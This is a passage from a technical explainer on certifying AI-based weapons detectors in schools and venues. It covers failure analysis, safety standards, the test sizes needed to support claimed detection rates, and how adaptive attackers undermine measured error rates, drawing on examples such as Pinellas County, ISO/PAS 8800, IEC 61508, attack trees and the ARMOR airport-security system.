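A trial with an agreed pass mark is a control in an FMEA. It seems to have worked at Hempfield, because the school never depended on the new detector. StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons* reports that Smith invited the first schools to set acceptance criteria before bringing the system online. Nobody had independently audited his figures. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the company to publish its data and pay for an outside evaluation.

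The cause of the false alarms is less clear. TechSpot reported that Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". Wi-Fi signals bounce off walls and people as well as weapons, so the building could plausibly be the cause, as could electrical interference, among other things. But the software might also misclassify a binder as a gun at any site. The company could test this by sending the same binders and bottles through the detector in its laboratory and at the school. False alarms only at the school would point to the site as the cause, but if they also occurred in the laboratory, that would point to the training data.

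### When one failure causes the next

Pinellas County, Florida, tried weapons detectors at two high schools in April 2026. At Palm Harbor University High School, students had to take out laptops, ring binders, eyeglasses and umbrellas, and some waited in the rain, according to WUSF's *Pinellas County school faces delays due to weapon detector test* (2026). The district's safety director said vendors had warned of a backlog for the first week or two.

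The queue also created a danger. A parent quoted in Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas County Schools pause weapons detection pilot program* said it wound through the student car park, where her son stood between cars driven by teenagers who had just learned to drive. Students also said that the detectors were sometimes switched off to keep the lines moving, according to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program*. If so, the probability of detection was zero at those times. The district ended the trial in the schools after ten days.

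A standard FMEA would put the false alarms, the crowding and the switched-off detector in separate rows. Barsalou notes that the method overlooks failures caused by several events together. A fault tree can show such combinations, including common-cause failures. The rows are also linked in the district's findings, which Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* lists as a need for more trained staff, long lines, and a sensitivity setting that had to be adjusted. Lowering the sensitivity would shorten the lines but let more weapons through, so the team would have to rate both failures again after changing it.

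A software update can lower a detector's average miss rate while making it miss more weapons of one type. Suppose 80% of weapons are handguns, which the detector misses 2% of the time, and 20% are large knives, which it misses 42% of the time. An update cuts the miss rate for knives to 20% but raises the rate for handguns to 5%. The average miss rate falls from 10% to 8%, so a vendor who tests only the average would report an improvement, even though the detector now misses two and a half times as many handguns.

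### Parts that work as designed and still fail

Omnilert says that its software "did not malfunction in any way" at Antioch. After a gun got into a school in Ambridge, Pennsylvania, Evolv similarly said that its scanner had correctly flagged the student's bag and that the district's search had missed the gun, according to CBS News. Both companies may be right, and if so, a safety analysis that looks only for broken parts would miss both failures.

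Carmakers face the same problem with driver assistance. The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for *functional insufficiencies*, which are limits in what the system can do, and *triggering conditions*, which turn those limits into hazards. In a weapons detector, software that recognises only visible guns has a functional insufficiency, and a pistol under a jacket is a triggering condition. Engineers have to deal with known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones.

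A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to software that recognises stop signs. The engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, then work out what the software must achieve. In the example, it must correctly detect a sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. A second requirement limits false detections, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

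The engineers must also define the *input space*, the range of conditions in which the software must work. Hawkins varies rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. The developers must tell the people designing the rest of the car where the software falls short, so that they can compensate. People who did not develop the software create the data for the final tests.

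Much of this could apply to weapons detectors. A vendor could define the input space by distance, lighting, clothing, crowd density and the contents of bags, and give each venue a list of known insufficiencies. ZeroEyes already states how much of the frame a gun must fill to be detected. At Antioch, marking such a list on a floor plan could have shown the district where in the cafeteria the software could not detect a gun. Treating misses and false detections as separate hazards also suits screening.

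Hawkins's example combines misses, false detections and position errors into a single score, which must reach at least 0.90. This would suit screening badly, because a weapons detector could reach such a score with few false alarms but too many missed guns, or the reverse. A certifier should therefore score the two errors separately.

Other differences are more fundamental. Road authorities make stop signs uniform and easy to see, whereas people hide weapons. A car usually gets many pictures of a sign as it approaches and can check them against its GPS location, but a gun may become visible only when the shooting starts. If the camera image is unusable, the car can switch to a safe state. A school entrance has no such simple safe state, because closing it leaves students outside and opening it lets them in unscreened. Both standards also concern road vehicles, so a screening vendor can borrow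 their methods but shouldn't cite compliance as proof that a detector is safe in a school.

### Following the instructions instead of the parts

An FMEA of the alert system would probably list the software, the network, the phones and the reviewers, but police can still respond to a false alarm when all of these work properly. At Kenwood, for example, the principal acted on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. She was on the list of people meant to receive alerts, so a row for "alert sent to the wrong person" would not have covered this case.

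System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst names the harms to prevent, then draws a diagram of who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The table applies these four questions to two instructions.

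| What goes wrong | "Send the police" | "Cancel the alert" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | Each recipient of a real alert assumes that someone else has called | Reviewers recognise a musical instrument but don't tell the dispatcher |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | A recipient calls about a cancelled alert | Reviewers cancel an alert about a real gun |
| It comes too early or too late | The call precedes the review, or follows the shooting | The cancellation arrives after officers have drawn their guns |
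| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Officers leave before finding the gun, or keep searching after the cancellation | Does not apply, because cancelling is a single act |

The analyst then looks for reasons why a sensible person might do each of these things. Often the person has outdated information. A principal who believes that an alert is still active will reasonably call for help. Changing the information she gets would achieve more than telling her to be more careful, for instance by replacing the original picture on her phone with the cancellation and asking her to confirm that she has seen it.

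Limiting who receives alerts removes some of these possibilities. Chartiers Valley, another Pennsylvania district that adopted Wi-AI, planned to notify only its school police officers, the superintendent and one other designated person. But a short list makes the failure in the first row more dangerous if everyone on it is in a meeting, so the district would also need a deputy for each recipient.

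STPA also covers decisions made long before an alert. At Antioch, someone chose which cameras would run the software. In Pinellas, if the students are right, someone decided to turn off the detectors. For each decision, an analyst would ask who could make it and what they knew about the weapons the system would then miss.

STPA produces a long list of possible failures and requirements but doesn't estimate how likely the failures are, so a school with little money still needs ratings or a fault tree to choose among them.

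### Why occurrence cannot stand for the likelihood of an attack

The occurrence rating makes sense for accidental failures, such as a power supply breaking down, but an attacker may choose when and where to exploit a weakness. Suppose a camera system has a blind spot covering 2% of a building. If guns appeared at random places, one in 50 would appear there, and the team might give the failure a low occurrence rating. But an attacker who knew about the blind spot could use it every time.

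The gateway that loses power had ratings of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which give a risk priority number (RPN) of 60. If an attacker could cause that failure at will, an occurrence rating of 10 would be more realistic, and the RPN would rise to 300. But this rating would assume that an attacker exists, knows about the weakness and wants to use it, which the team can't determine from records of past power failures.

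Nigam and colleagues also point out that occurrence in an FMEA reflects the likelihood of faults, not attacks, but that security engineers can still use the severity ratings and listed causes to decide which attacks to examine first. A school can therefore use occurrence to rank accidental failures and give its security staff every row with a severity of 9 or 10, including rows with a low RPN.

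## How much testing it takes to support a claimed detection rate

The 42% miss rate for large knives in the fault-tree examples comes from 24 walk-throughs, in which the scanner missed ten knives. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 63%. A certifier who wants a narrower range needs more trials, and can calculate how many before the test starts.

### Tests with few or no misses

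Suppose a vendor claims that its gateway detects at least 90% of handguns. Testers carry handguns through it n times, and it raises an alarm every time. If the true detection probability were exactly 90% and the trials were independent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9ⁿ. For ten trials that is 35%, so ten out of ten is weak evidence. For 29 trials it is 4.7%. A detector that falls short of the claim would then pass less than 5% of the time, and statisticians say that a pass supports the claim at 95% confidence. For a test with no misses, the rule is

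n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(claimed detection probability).

If the detector does miss, the certifier uses the exact binomial distribution. With m as the claimed miss probability, a detector that only just meets the claim will miss k or fewer weapons with probability

Σ C(n, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k.

The required n is the smallest number of trials that brings this sum down to 5%. The table gives the results at 95% confidence.

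| Claimed detection probability | Trials if no misses | Trials if one miss | Trials if two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The same formula gives the highest detection rate that a finished test can support. A score of 29 out of 29 supports 90.2%, but 28 out of 29 supports only 84.7%, and 27 out of 29 only 79.8%. Slides by Sandia, a US national laboratory, on X-ray algorithms for border inspections list scores such as three out of three on staged images. On its own, that result supports a detection rate of 37%.

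Small tests also fail many good detectors. One that detects 95% of weapons has only a 23% chance of scoring 29 out of 29, so its vendor has good reason to want a longer test. But the vendor shouldn't extend the test to 46 trials after one miss in the first 29. That would give the detector two chances to pass, which raises the probability of passing a detector that catches exactly 90% of weapons from under 5% to about 7%. If the vendor runs up to ten separate 29-trial tests and reports only a perfect score, the probability is 38%. The certifier therefore has to fix the number of trials and the pass mark in advance, and see every attempt. The FTC's allegation that Evolv had negative findings removed from a test report illustrates the risk of selective reporting.

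### Trials that repeat one another

These numbers assume that the trials are independent. In practice, a small team may carry the same few weapons through the same gateway all afternoon. If one tester wears the handgun where the sensor picks it up easily, his thirtieth pass adds little information to his first. Replaying one X-ray image 299 times counts as one trial, since the software's answer will not change. Thousands of video frames of one actor in one corridor provide little more evidence than that.

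Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If n trials come in groups of g, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (g − 1)·ρ)

independent trials. Suppose ten testers make 30 passes each, all detected, and ρ is 0.2. The 300 passes are worth about 44, which supports a claim of 93% instead of 99%. If each tester's passes always gave the same result, ρ would be 1 and the test would be worth ten trials, enough for 74%. A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the certifier has to assume a value or, better, ask for fewer passes by more testers with more weapons and bags.

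Each class of weapon also needs its own sample. If testers carry 290 handguns and nine knives and the gateway detects them all, the vendor can claim a 99% detection rate for that mix, but the nine knives alone support a claim of only 72% for knives. Separate 99% claims for five classes take 5 × 299 = 1,495 trials. Even then, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of five false claims could be as high as 23%. To keep that chance to 5%, the certifier can test each class at 99% confidence, which requires 459 trials per class, or 2,295 in total.

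At 30 seconds a pass, the testing takes about 19 hours of walking, and it must be repeated for each sensitivity setting customers can select. Most vendors could afford this, but making the 459 knife trials realistically different from one another is harder.

### Why ordinary use reveals only one of the errors

A school finds out about its false alarms every day, when guards search the bags that set off the detector and find laptops. Baltimore City's 14,000 daily entries would be enough to estimate a 30% alarm rate to within about 0.8 percentage points in one day if the entries were independent. Students bring the same laptops every day, so the entries are not fully independent, but a few weeks of data from several schools would give a good estimate.

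Misses leave no such record, because nobody knows who was armed. If one entry in 10,000 involves a gun, a test would need 290,000 entries to include 29 guns on average, and guards would have to search everyone thoroughly to identify them. Random searches would find few of the missed guns. At that base rate and a 90% detection probability, a district with 14,000 entries a day would miss about one gun a week. If guards searched 1% of the people the gateways had cleared, or about 98 a day, they would find one of those guns roughly every four school years.

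If no one carries a gun through a field trial, the trial has a sample size of zero for gun detection, however many people are screened. A detector that could not detect any gun would produce the same results, as it would have in the New York subway pilot. To measure how often a detector misses guns, certifiers therefore have to rely on staged tests, including red-team tests, in which testers try to evade detection.

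### The mix in the test and the mix at the door

The *operational profile* is the mix of people, objects and conditions that a system meets in real use. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, treats it as the benchmark for judging how a system behaves and argues that it has to reflect the full range of conditions expected over the system's life. Overall error rates depend on this mix because they are weighted averages:

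overall rate = Σ (share of each group) × (rate for that group).

A gateway might alarm on 40% of unarmed people with a laptop and 3% of those without. Its false-alarm rate would then be 3.7% at a concert where 2% of visitors bring a laptop. The vendor could truthfully quote that figure to a school where 80% of students bring one, although the rate there would be 32.6%.

The detection probability shifts in the same way. If software finds 97% of weapons in lightly packed bags and 80% in cluttered ones, it will find about 95% in a test where nine bags in ten are lightly packed, but only about 85% at an airport where three in ten are. An airport that knows the rate for each kind of bag can repeat this calculation with its own proportions. But if the laboratory tested only 20 cluttered bags, this airport's estimate will depend mostly on those 20.

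The bag example uses invented figures, but the effect is real. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) cites an evaluation by Isaac-Medina and colleagues on three public collections of X-ray images, in which heavy clutter and differences between training and test data substantially reduced detection. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) also lists the variety of scanners among the obstacles to reliable detection. The vendors in CASRA's survey were less concerned, and most said that their software needed no separate calibration after installation. CASRA infers from this that the software tolerates differences between scanners of the same model. Some vendors test each installation with prohibited items in real bags, while others are confident enough to skip this test. A certifier should require it, because it is the only one of these tests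 that uses the airport's own equipment.

Good results in a single setting can be particularly misleading. For their bachelor thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a camera system that recognises authorised people at the gate of a hazardous area. It reached 97% accuracy with a small group of people in an unchanging setting. They warn that they did not test it under other conditions. Vendors' brochures often leave out this kind of warning.

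### Images for training and images for testing

APIDS vendors told CASRA that software needs hundreds, if not thousands, of images to learn one type of prohibited item. Images of harmless bags are plentiful, but someone has to pack and scan the bags that contain weapons.

The shortage is worst for gun parts. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), an EU-funded study released in February, calls the systems "data constrained". Police and customs officers report that parts make up a growing share of the firearms they seize. Many parts are small, and newer materials and 3D printing produce guns that look different in an X-ray image. The study also found that outsiders have had difficulty verifying vendors' claims, and it suggests a European reference library of images for training and testing. The library's operator would need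 to withhold some images from vendors, because testing software on images it was trained on can overstate its detection rate.

A shortage of images weakens testing as well as training. If a laboratory can obtain only 20 different images of a gun part, even a perfect score supports a claimed detection probability of no more than 86%.

Developers can get around the shortage with synthetic images, either by merging a picture of a weapon into one of a harmless bag or by having software generate the weapon. The US Department of Homeland Security has paid for a set of 250 synthetic CT images. In HSToday's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool*, programme manager John Fortune says that few images of specially packed bags are available and that some developers find the vetting required to see them prohibitive. A spokesperson told FedScoop that synthetic data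 could support testing and evaluation as well as development. Even if all 250 images contained a weapon, they would be too few to support a 99% claim.

Using synthetic images for training is easier to defend than using them for certification. If synthetic training images are poor, a test on real bags will expose the problem, but a test made of synthetic images has no such check. In *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025), adding generated images to real ones improved several detectors on three public datasets. CASRA points out, however, that merging can leave artefacts, which software might learn to detect instead of the weapon. If the test images came from the same merging process as the training images, the software could score well and still miss real knives.

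Merged images also make a test look larger than it is. Merging each of 30 knives into images of 100 bags gives 3,000 images but only 30 different knives. Staged walk-throughs have a similar weakness, because a few employees walking steadily through an empty entrance don't represent a crowd of teenagers hurrying to class.

### What vendors claimed in 2023

The public version of CASRA's 2023 survey gives numerical detection rates for only two of the ten vendors.

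| Vendor | Claimed detection probability | Claimed false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuctech | 85–98% for all objects | Below 5% |
| Rapiscan | Guns and blunt objects at least 90%, grenades at least 85%, knives at least 80% | Below 10% |
| Smiths Detection | "High and at least comparable to human operators" | Below 10% |
| Seven others | Not given | Not given |

These figures are now out of date. Rapiscan and Smiths did not update their answers for 2023, so theirs come from the first survey, which began in 2021. CASRA's warning against comparing the vendors also applies, because a company that tested mostly large kitchen knives could report a higher detection rate than a competitor that had better software but tested it on smaller blades.

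Some vendors said they had measured their rates on thousands of images, either all real or a mix of real and synthetic. Thousands of independent images would be more than enough to support a 90% claim. The survey doesn't show how many different weapons those images contained, and a buyer needs that number to judge the claim.

### Where a 90% detector stands in IEC 61508

Chemical plants, railways and machine makers have long set numerical targets for protective equipment. Their general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers *functional safety*, meaning that a protective function works when needed. It grades these functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the average probability of failure on demand. The last column below uses the earlier formula to show how many trials without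 a failure would support each level's upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 29,956 |

A detector that misses 10% of weapons fails with a probability of exactly 0.1, so it doesn't reach even SIL 1, the lowest level. If the protective function includes the guard's search and guards overlook 5% of flagged weapons, the detector has to miss fewer than 5.3% of weapons for the whole function to reach SIL 1.

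The low-demand category fits a school that encounters a gun only once in several years, but not a stadium with six weapons at every match. For frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Passing 29 trials wouldn't be enough for SIL 1 either, because the standard also governs how engineers specify, build and check the system. Its numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, while it treats software faults as systematic, and a classifier's misses don't fit neatly into either category.

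A detector that falls short of SIL 1 can still be useful. One that finds 90% of weapons cuts the number getting past it by a factor of ten, and a venue can count that reduction alongside guards and locked side doors. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope of the standard's next edition in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. That scope excludes a single system that can make the risk tolerable by itself and needs less than SIL 1 to do so.

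A SIL for detecting weapons would also leave out the harm from false alarms. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson treat wrongly refusing an authorised person as a usability problem, which is reasonable for a factory gate. A false alarm that brings armed police is a safety failure, so a venue would have to set a separate target for it.

### What the standards now say about machine learning

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition's general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed them as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

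The new edition sorts AI software into technology classes, an idea from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to class I software. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. According to BSI's text of the draft scope, the standard covers class I software, and class II software that meets the additional requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. A neural network trained on pictures of guns would probably belong in class II at best, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a gun looks like from every angle.

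Neither companion document makes it easy for a vendor to get a certificate. TR 5469 is meant to make developers aware of AI's properties, risk factors and constraints, according to its German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that the report offers guidance and imposes no requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part of TS 22440 as guidance too. That part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A weapons detector belongs to the first group, and an ordinary metal detector behind it could belong to the second. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed voting on it in April 2026.

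The third edition of IEC 61508 also revises its guidance on "proven in use", according to IEC. Under this approach, a long record of successful operation can count as evidence for existing software. Such a record is convincing only if the operator knows how often the function had to act and notices every failure. The operator of a weapons detector doesn't know how many weapons passed through it and doesn't notice every miss, so ten years without a reported incident in 800 schools cannot replace staged tests.

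### How far testing can go

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, is one of two 1993 papers on the limits of proving very high reliability by testing. It considers aircraft software with a target of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the no-failure rule, supporting that target at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years. If engineers instead combine several less reliable programs that check one another, the calculation depends on the programs failing independently, which Butler and Finelli argued nobody could establish to the required precision.

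Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if engineers start with no other evidence and a program runs for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about even. A similar result holds for a weapons test. If every detection probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand, then after 29 detections in 29 trials the chance of another 29 in a row is 30/59, or 51%.

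A competent laboratory can test claims of 90% or 99% detection, which are far from the aircraft target. Testing becomes difficult at about 99.9%, where it takes nearly 3,000 trials for each kind of weapon and even a small correlation between trials undermines the result. After an update, it is unclear whether all the trials must be repeated. CASRA notes that prerecorded images would make recertification cheaper for APIDS, although in 2023 it knew of no finished open standard for supplying them. Gateways are harder to retest this way unless the vendor stores the raw sensor signals from each pass.

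Very low rates are easier to establish for false alarms. To show that fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 ends with an armed response, a district would need 29,956 false alarms in a row, with none leading to an armed response. At 4,200 alerts a day, Baltimore City's gateways would produce that many in just over seven school days. A longer count would be wise, because so short a period covers only a few guards and principals on ordinary mornings.

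## Why adversaries who adapt undermine measured error rates

Even a very long test measures only how often a detector catches the weapons the testers chose to carry. An attacker may pick the weapon, entrance or day for which the defences are weakest.

### One detector, two detection rates

Suppose a laboratory tests a gateway with three classes of weapon.

| Weapon class | Share of the test | Detection probability | Contribution to the average |
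|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| B | 40% | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| C | 10% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| All | 100% | | 0.93 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a detection probability of 93%. But an attacker who knows about class C and can get such a weapon faces a detection probability of 60%, so the chance of getting past the gateway is 40% instead of 7%.

Many people who bring a weapon won't know or care how the gateway works. If a share i of all those who bring weapons exploit the weakness, and the rest carry the same mix of weapons as the test used, the gateway detects 0.93 − 0.33i of all weapons. It detects about 90% if one in ten exploits the weakness and 77% if half do. A venue has no good way to measure i. Someone who has planned an attack for months may have studied the gateway much more closely than a student who carries a knife out of fear.

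An attacker may prefer a weapon that is easier to detect if it can do more harm. Suppose weapons in classes A and B can do ten times as much harm as those in class C. Multiplying each class's miss rate by its harm gives an expected harm of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units for A, 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for B and 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 for C. An attacker who wanted to do the most harm would choose B.

False-alarm rates have the same weakness. They are measured on ordinary visitors, so they don't predict what happens when somebody sets off alarms on purpose to cause a lockdown or wear out the guards.

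### The fault tree when someone is choosing the branch

In the earlier fault tree, a perfect detector cut the share of armed people who get in from 16% to about 7%. That result assumes that somebody opens a side door for 10% of them, whatever happens at the main entrance. But an attacker with a friend inside can arrange for the door to be opened. The attacker then has a 20% chance of getting in through the side door, which is the chance that nobody there intervenes, and a 14.5% chance (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) through the main entrance. A perfect detector would lower the chance at the main entrance to 5%, but this attacker would still use the side door and succeed 20% of the time.

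The probability of a basic event depends on the defence. Strengthening one branch can make an attacker more likely to use another, so an analyst who lowers the detector's miss rate but leaves the other probabilities unchanged will overstate the benefit of the improvement.

### The argument over threat × vulnerability × consequence

A formula common in US homeland security makes the same assumption on a larger scale:

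risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticizes a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability), and the loss if it does (consequence). He argues that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors, that the risks it produces can't simply be added up, and that its scores don't show how best to spend a budget. He also calls the numbers subjective and ambiguous.

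*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses invented data to show how badly the formula can mislead. In its example, a defender has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers were highly trained.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trained attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
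| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B. In the bottom row, type A seems four times as likely to succeed, but only because the trained attackers nearly always chose it. The defender sees only that row and so strengthens the defences against type A. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, a larger share of them will succeed. A school that knows only where staff have found weapons in the past has the same problem.

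A prediction can also fail because the attacker learns of it. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who learns how the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacker then chooses the third, so any ranking the defender makes will be wrong.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more moderate. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break risk into parts, but called their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a choice that changes one factor affects the others. The department's models for floods and earthquakes, by contrast, were close to the state of the art. Rivers don't rise in response to weak points in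 a levee. For intelligent adversaries, the review advised replacing fixed probabilities with models, including game-theoretic ones, that let the threat change in response to the defence.

In 2008, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* judged event trees, which follow an attack from one uncertain step to the next, insufficient on their own for modelling terrorism. DHS staff alleged "significant scientific and factual inaccuracies" in the review. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) replied to it with the main defence of probabilities, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that analysts can estimate probabilities for the present defences and reassess them whenever the defences change. They admitted that it is nearly impossible to know whether an adversary has noticed a new defence, so they suggested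 showing decision-makers the old and new estimates together.

They also pointed out that people who avoid numbers often use vague language instead. A US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When one of the analysts who wrote it later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Brown and Cox's main objection, in their reply *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), was that analysts cannot base a probability on knowledge that only the attacker has. A certifier of weapons detectors can assume that attackers know about weaknesses that have appeared in the news or that anyone could notice by walking through a gateway every morning, and can reassess the probabilities as Ezell and colleagues suggest. Reassessment doesn't help with a weakness that only the attacker has found. Brown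 and Cox's examples show that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does, and it remains in wide use. *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found that the literature still mostly defines terrorism risk in terms of the same three factors.

### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999) proposed a diagram that looks like a fault tree but treats the branches as an attacker's options. The attacker's goal is at the top. If any one of several routes will achieve it, its cost is that of the cheapest route. If the attacker needs several steps, their costs are added together.

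In his example, the cheapest way for a thief without special equipment to open a safe is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe needed rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can use threats instead.

For probabilities, the equivalent rule is to replace the fault tree's OR formula with the highest probability among the branches. This suits an attacker who knows all the branches. Analysts can start from an existing fault tree, since Nigam and colleagues show how to turn each minimal cut set into an attack in which someone deliberately causes every event in the set.

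An attack–defence tree adds the defender's measures to an attack tree. Kordy and colleagues proposed this form in 2010, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). A defence blocks the attack step it is attached to, but an attacker may disable the defence, for instance by persuading someone to switch off a door alarm. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) notes that earlier methods quantified only the attacker's side, although defenders have limited budgets too. For each possible defence budget, its method finds the most effort the defender can force on an attacker.

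Suppose an attacker has three ways into a venue. An attack through the side door takes two days to arrange, one through a gateway that misses one class of weapon takes three, and one through the loading bay takes six. A door alarm costs $10,000 and would completely close the side-door route. Searching every bag costs $50,000 and would completely close the gateway route.

| Defences | Cost to the venue | Attacker's easiest remaining route |
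|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Side door, 2 days |
| Door alarm | $10,000 | Gateway, 3 days |
| Bag searches | $50,000 | Side door, 2 days |
| Both | $60,000 | Loading bay, 6 days |

Bag searches alone achieve nothing against this attacker, so they drop off the list of sensible purchases. Copae and colleagues' algorithms can produce such a list for trees with several hundred nodes. The list is only as good as the estimates of effort, and no algorithm can include a route that nobody thought of. Schneier recommends asking somebody else to add to the tree, possibly over several months.

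### A minimum for every class

A certifier can also set a separate minimum for each weapon class. The gateway in the first example would pass a requirement of 90% on average but fail a requirement of 90% for every class. The minimum can reflect harm as well. If h is the harm that a class of weapon can do and L the largest expected harm the authority will accept from a single attempt, the detection probability must be at least

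1 − L/h.

With L at 0.2 and the earlier harm values, classes A and B need 98% and class C needs 80%. The gateway passes for A and fails for B and C. Each class also needs its own sample, which makes the test longer.

Brown and Cox give a reason to spread protection even when one attack looks more likely. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. The defender can reduce the loss from a successful attack by 90% at one target or by 80% at both. An attacker who can learn nothing more will choose B, so guarding only B is best. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. On average, guarding only B then saves 54% of the loss from one successful attack, while guarding both saves 57.6%.

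Critics say this approach leads to overspending. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* accuses US officials of dwelling on worst cases, neglecting how unlikely they are and exaggerating what terrorists can do. In weapons screening, the approach can also mean stopping more people who carry nothing. A gateway might reach 90% detection for class C only at a threshold that stops a third of all visitors, which would be hard to justify if class C is rare and does little harm. Setting the minimum according to harm avoids part of this problem, and a certificate can report the average alongside the lowest result for any class.

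A list of classes also goes out of date. The EU Global Threats programme says that testing and certification standards must keep pace with firearms trafficking, and suggests refining them continually with help from trafficking experts. Even with a current list, a detector that finds 95% of class B weapons on average may hardly ever find one model in that class.

### Random checks at Los Angeles airport

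A defender who can't guard everything can at least be unpredictable. Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. *Deployed ARMOR protection*, the designers' conference paper, explains that limited resources prevent full coverage at all times, which lets adversaries observe and exploit patterns.

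*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it before responding. The plan is a set of probabilities, which ARMOR uses to draw each schedule at random. The program allows for several types of attacker with different aims, and police can override the result.

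To see why the probabilities matter, suppose a stadium has a main gate and a side gate but only one expert search team. The table gives the chance that an armed attacker gets in.

| | Attacker uses main gate | Attacker uses side gate |
|---|---|---|
| Team at main gate | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Team at side gate | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the team is always at the main gate, an attacker who has noticed will use the side gate and succeed 70% of the time. If it is always at the side gate, the attacker will use the main gate and succeed 40% of the time. Now suppose that the team is at the main gate with probability x. The attacker's chances are

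main gate: 0.10x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.40 − 0.30x

side gate: 0.70x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.10 + 0.60x.

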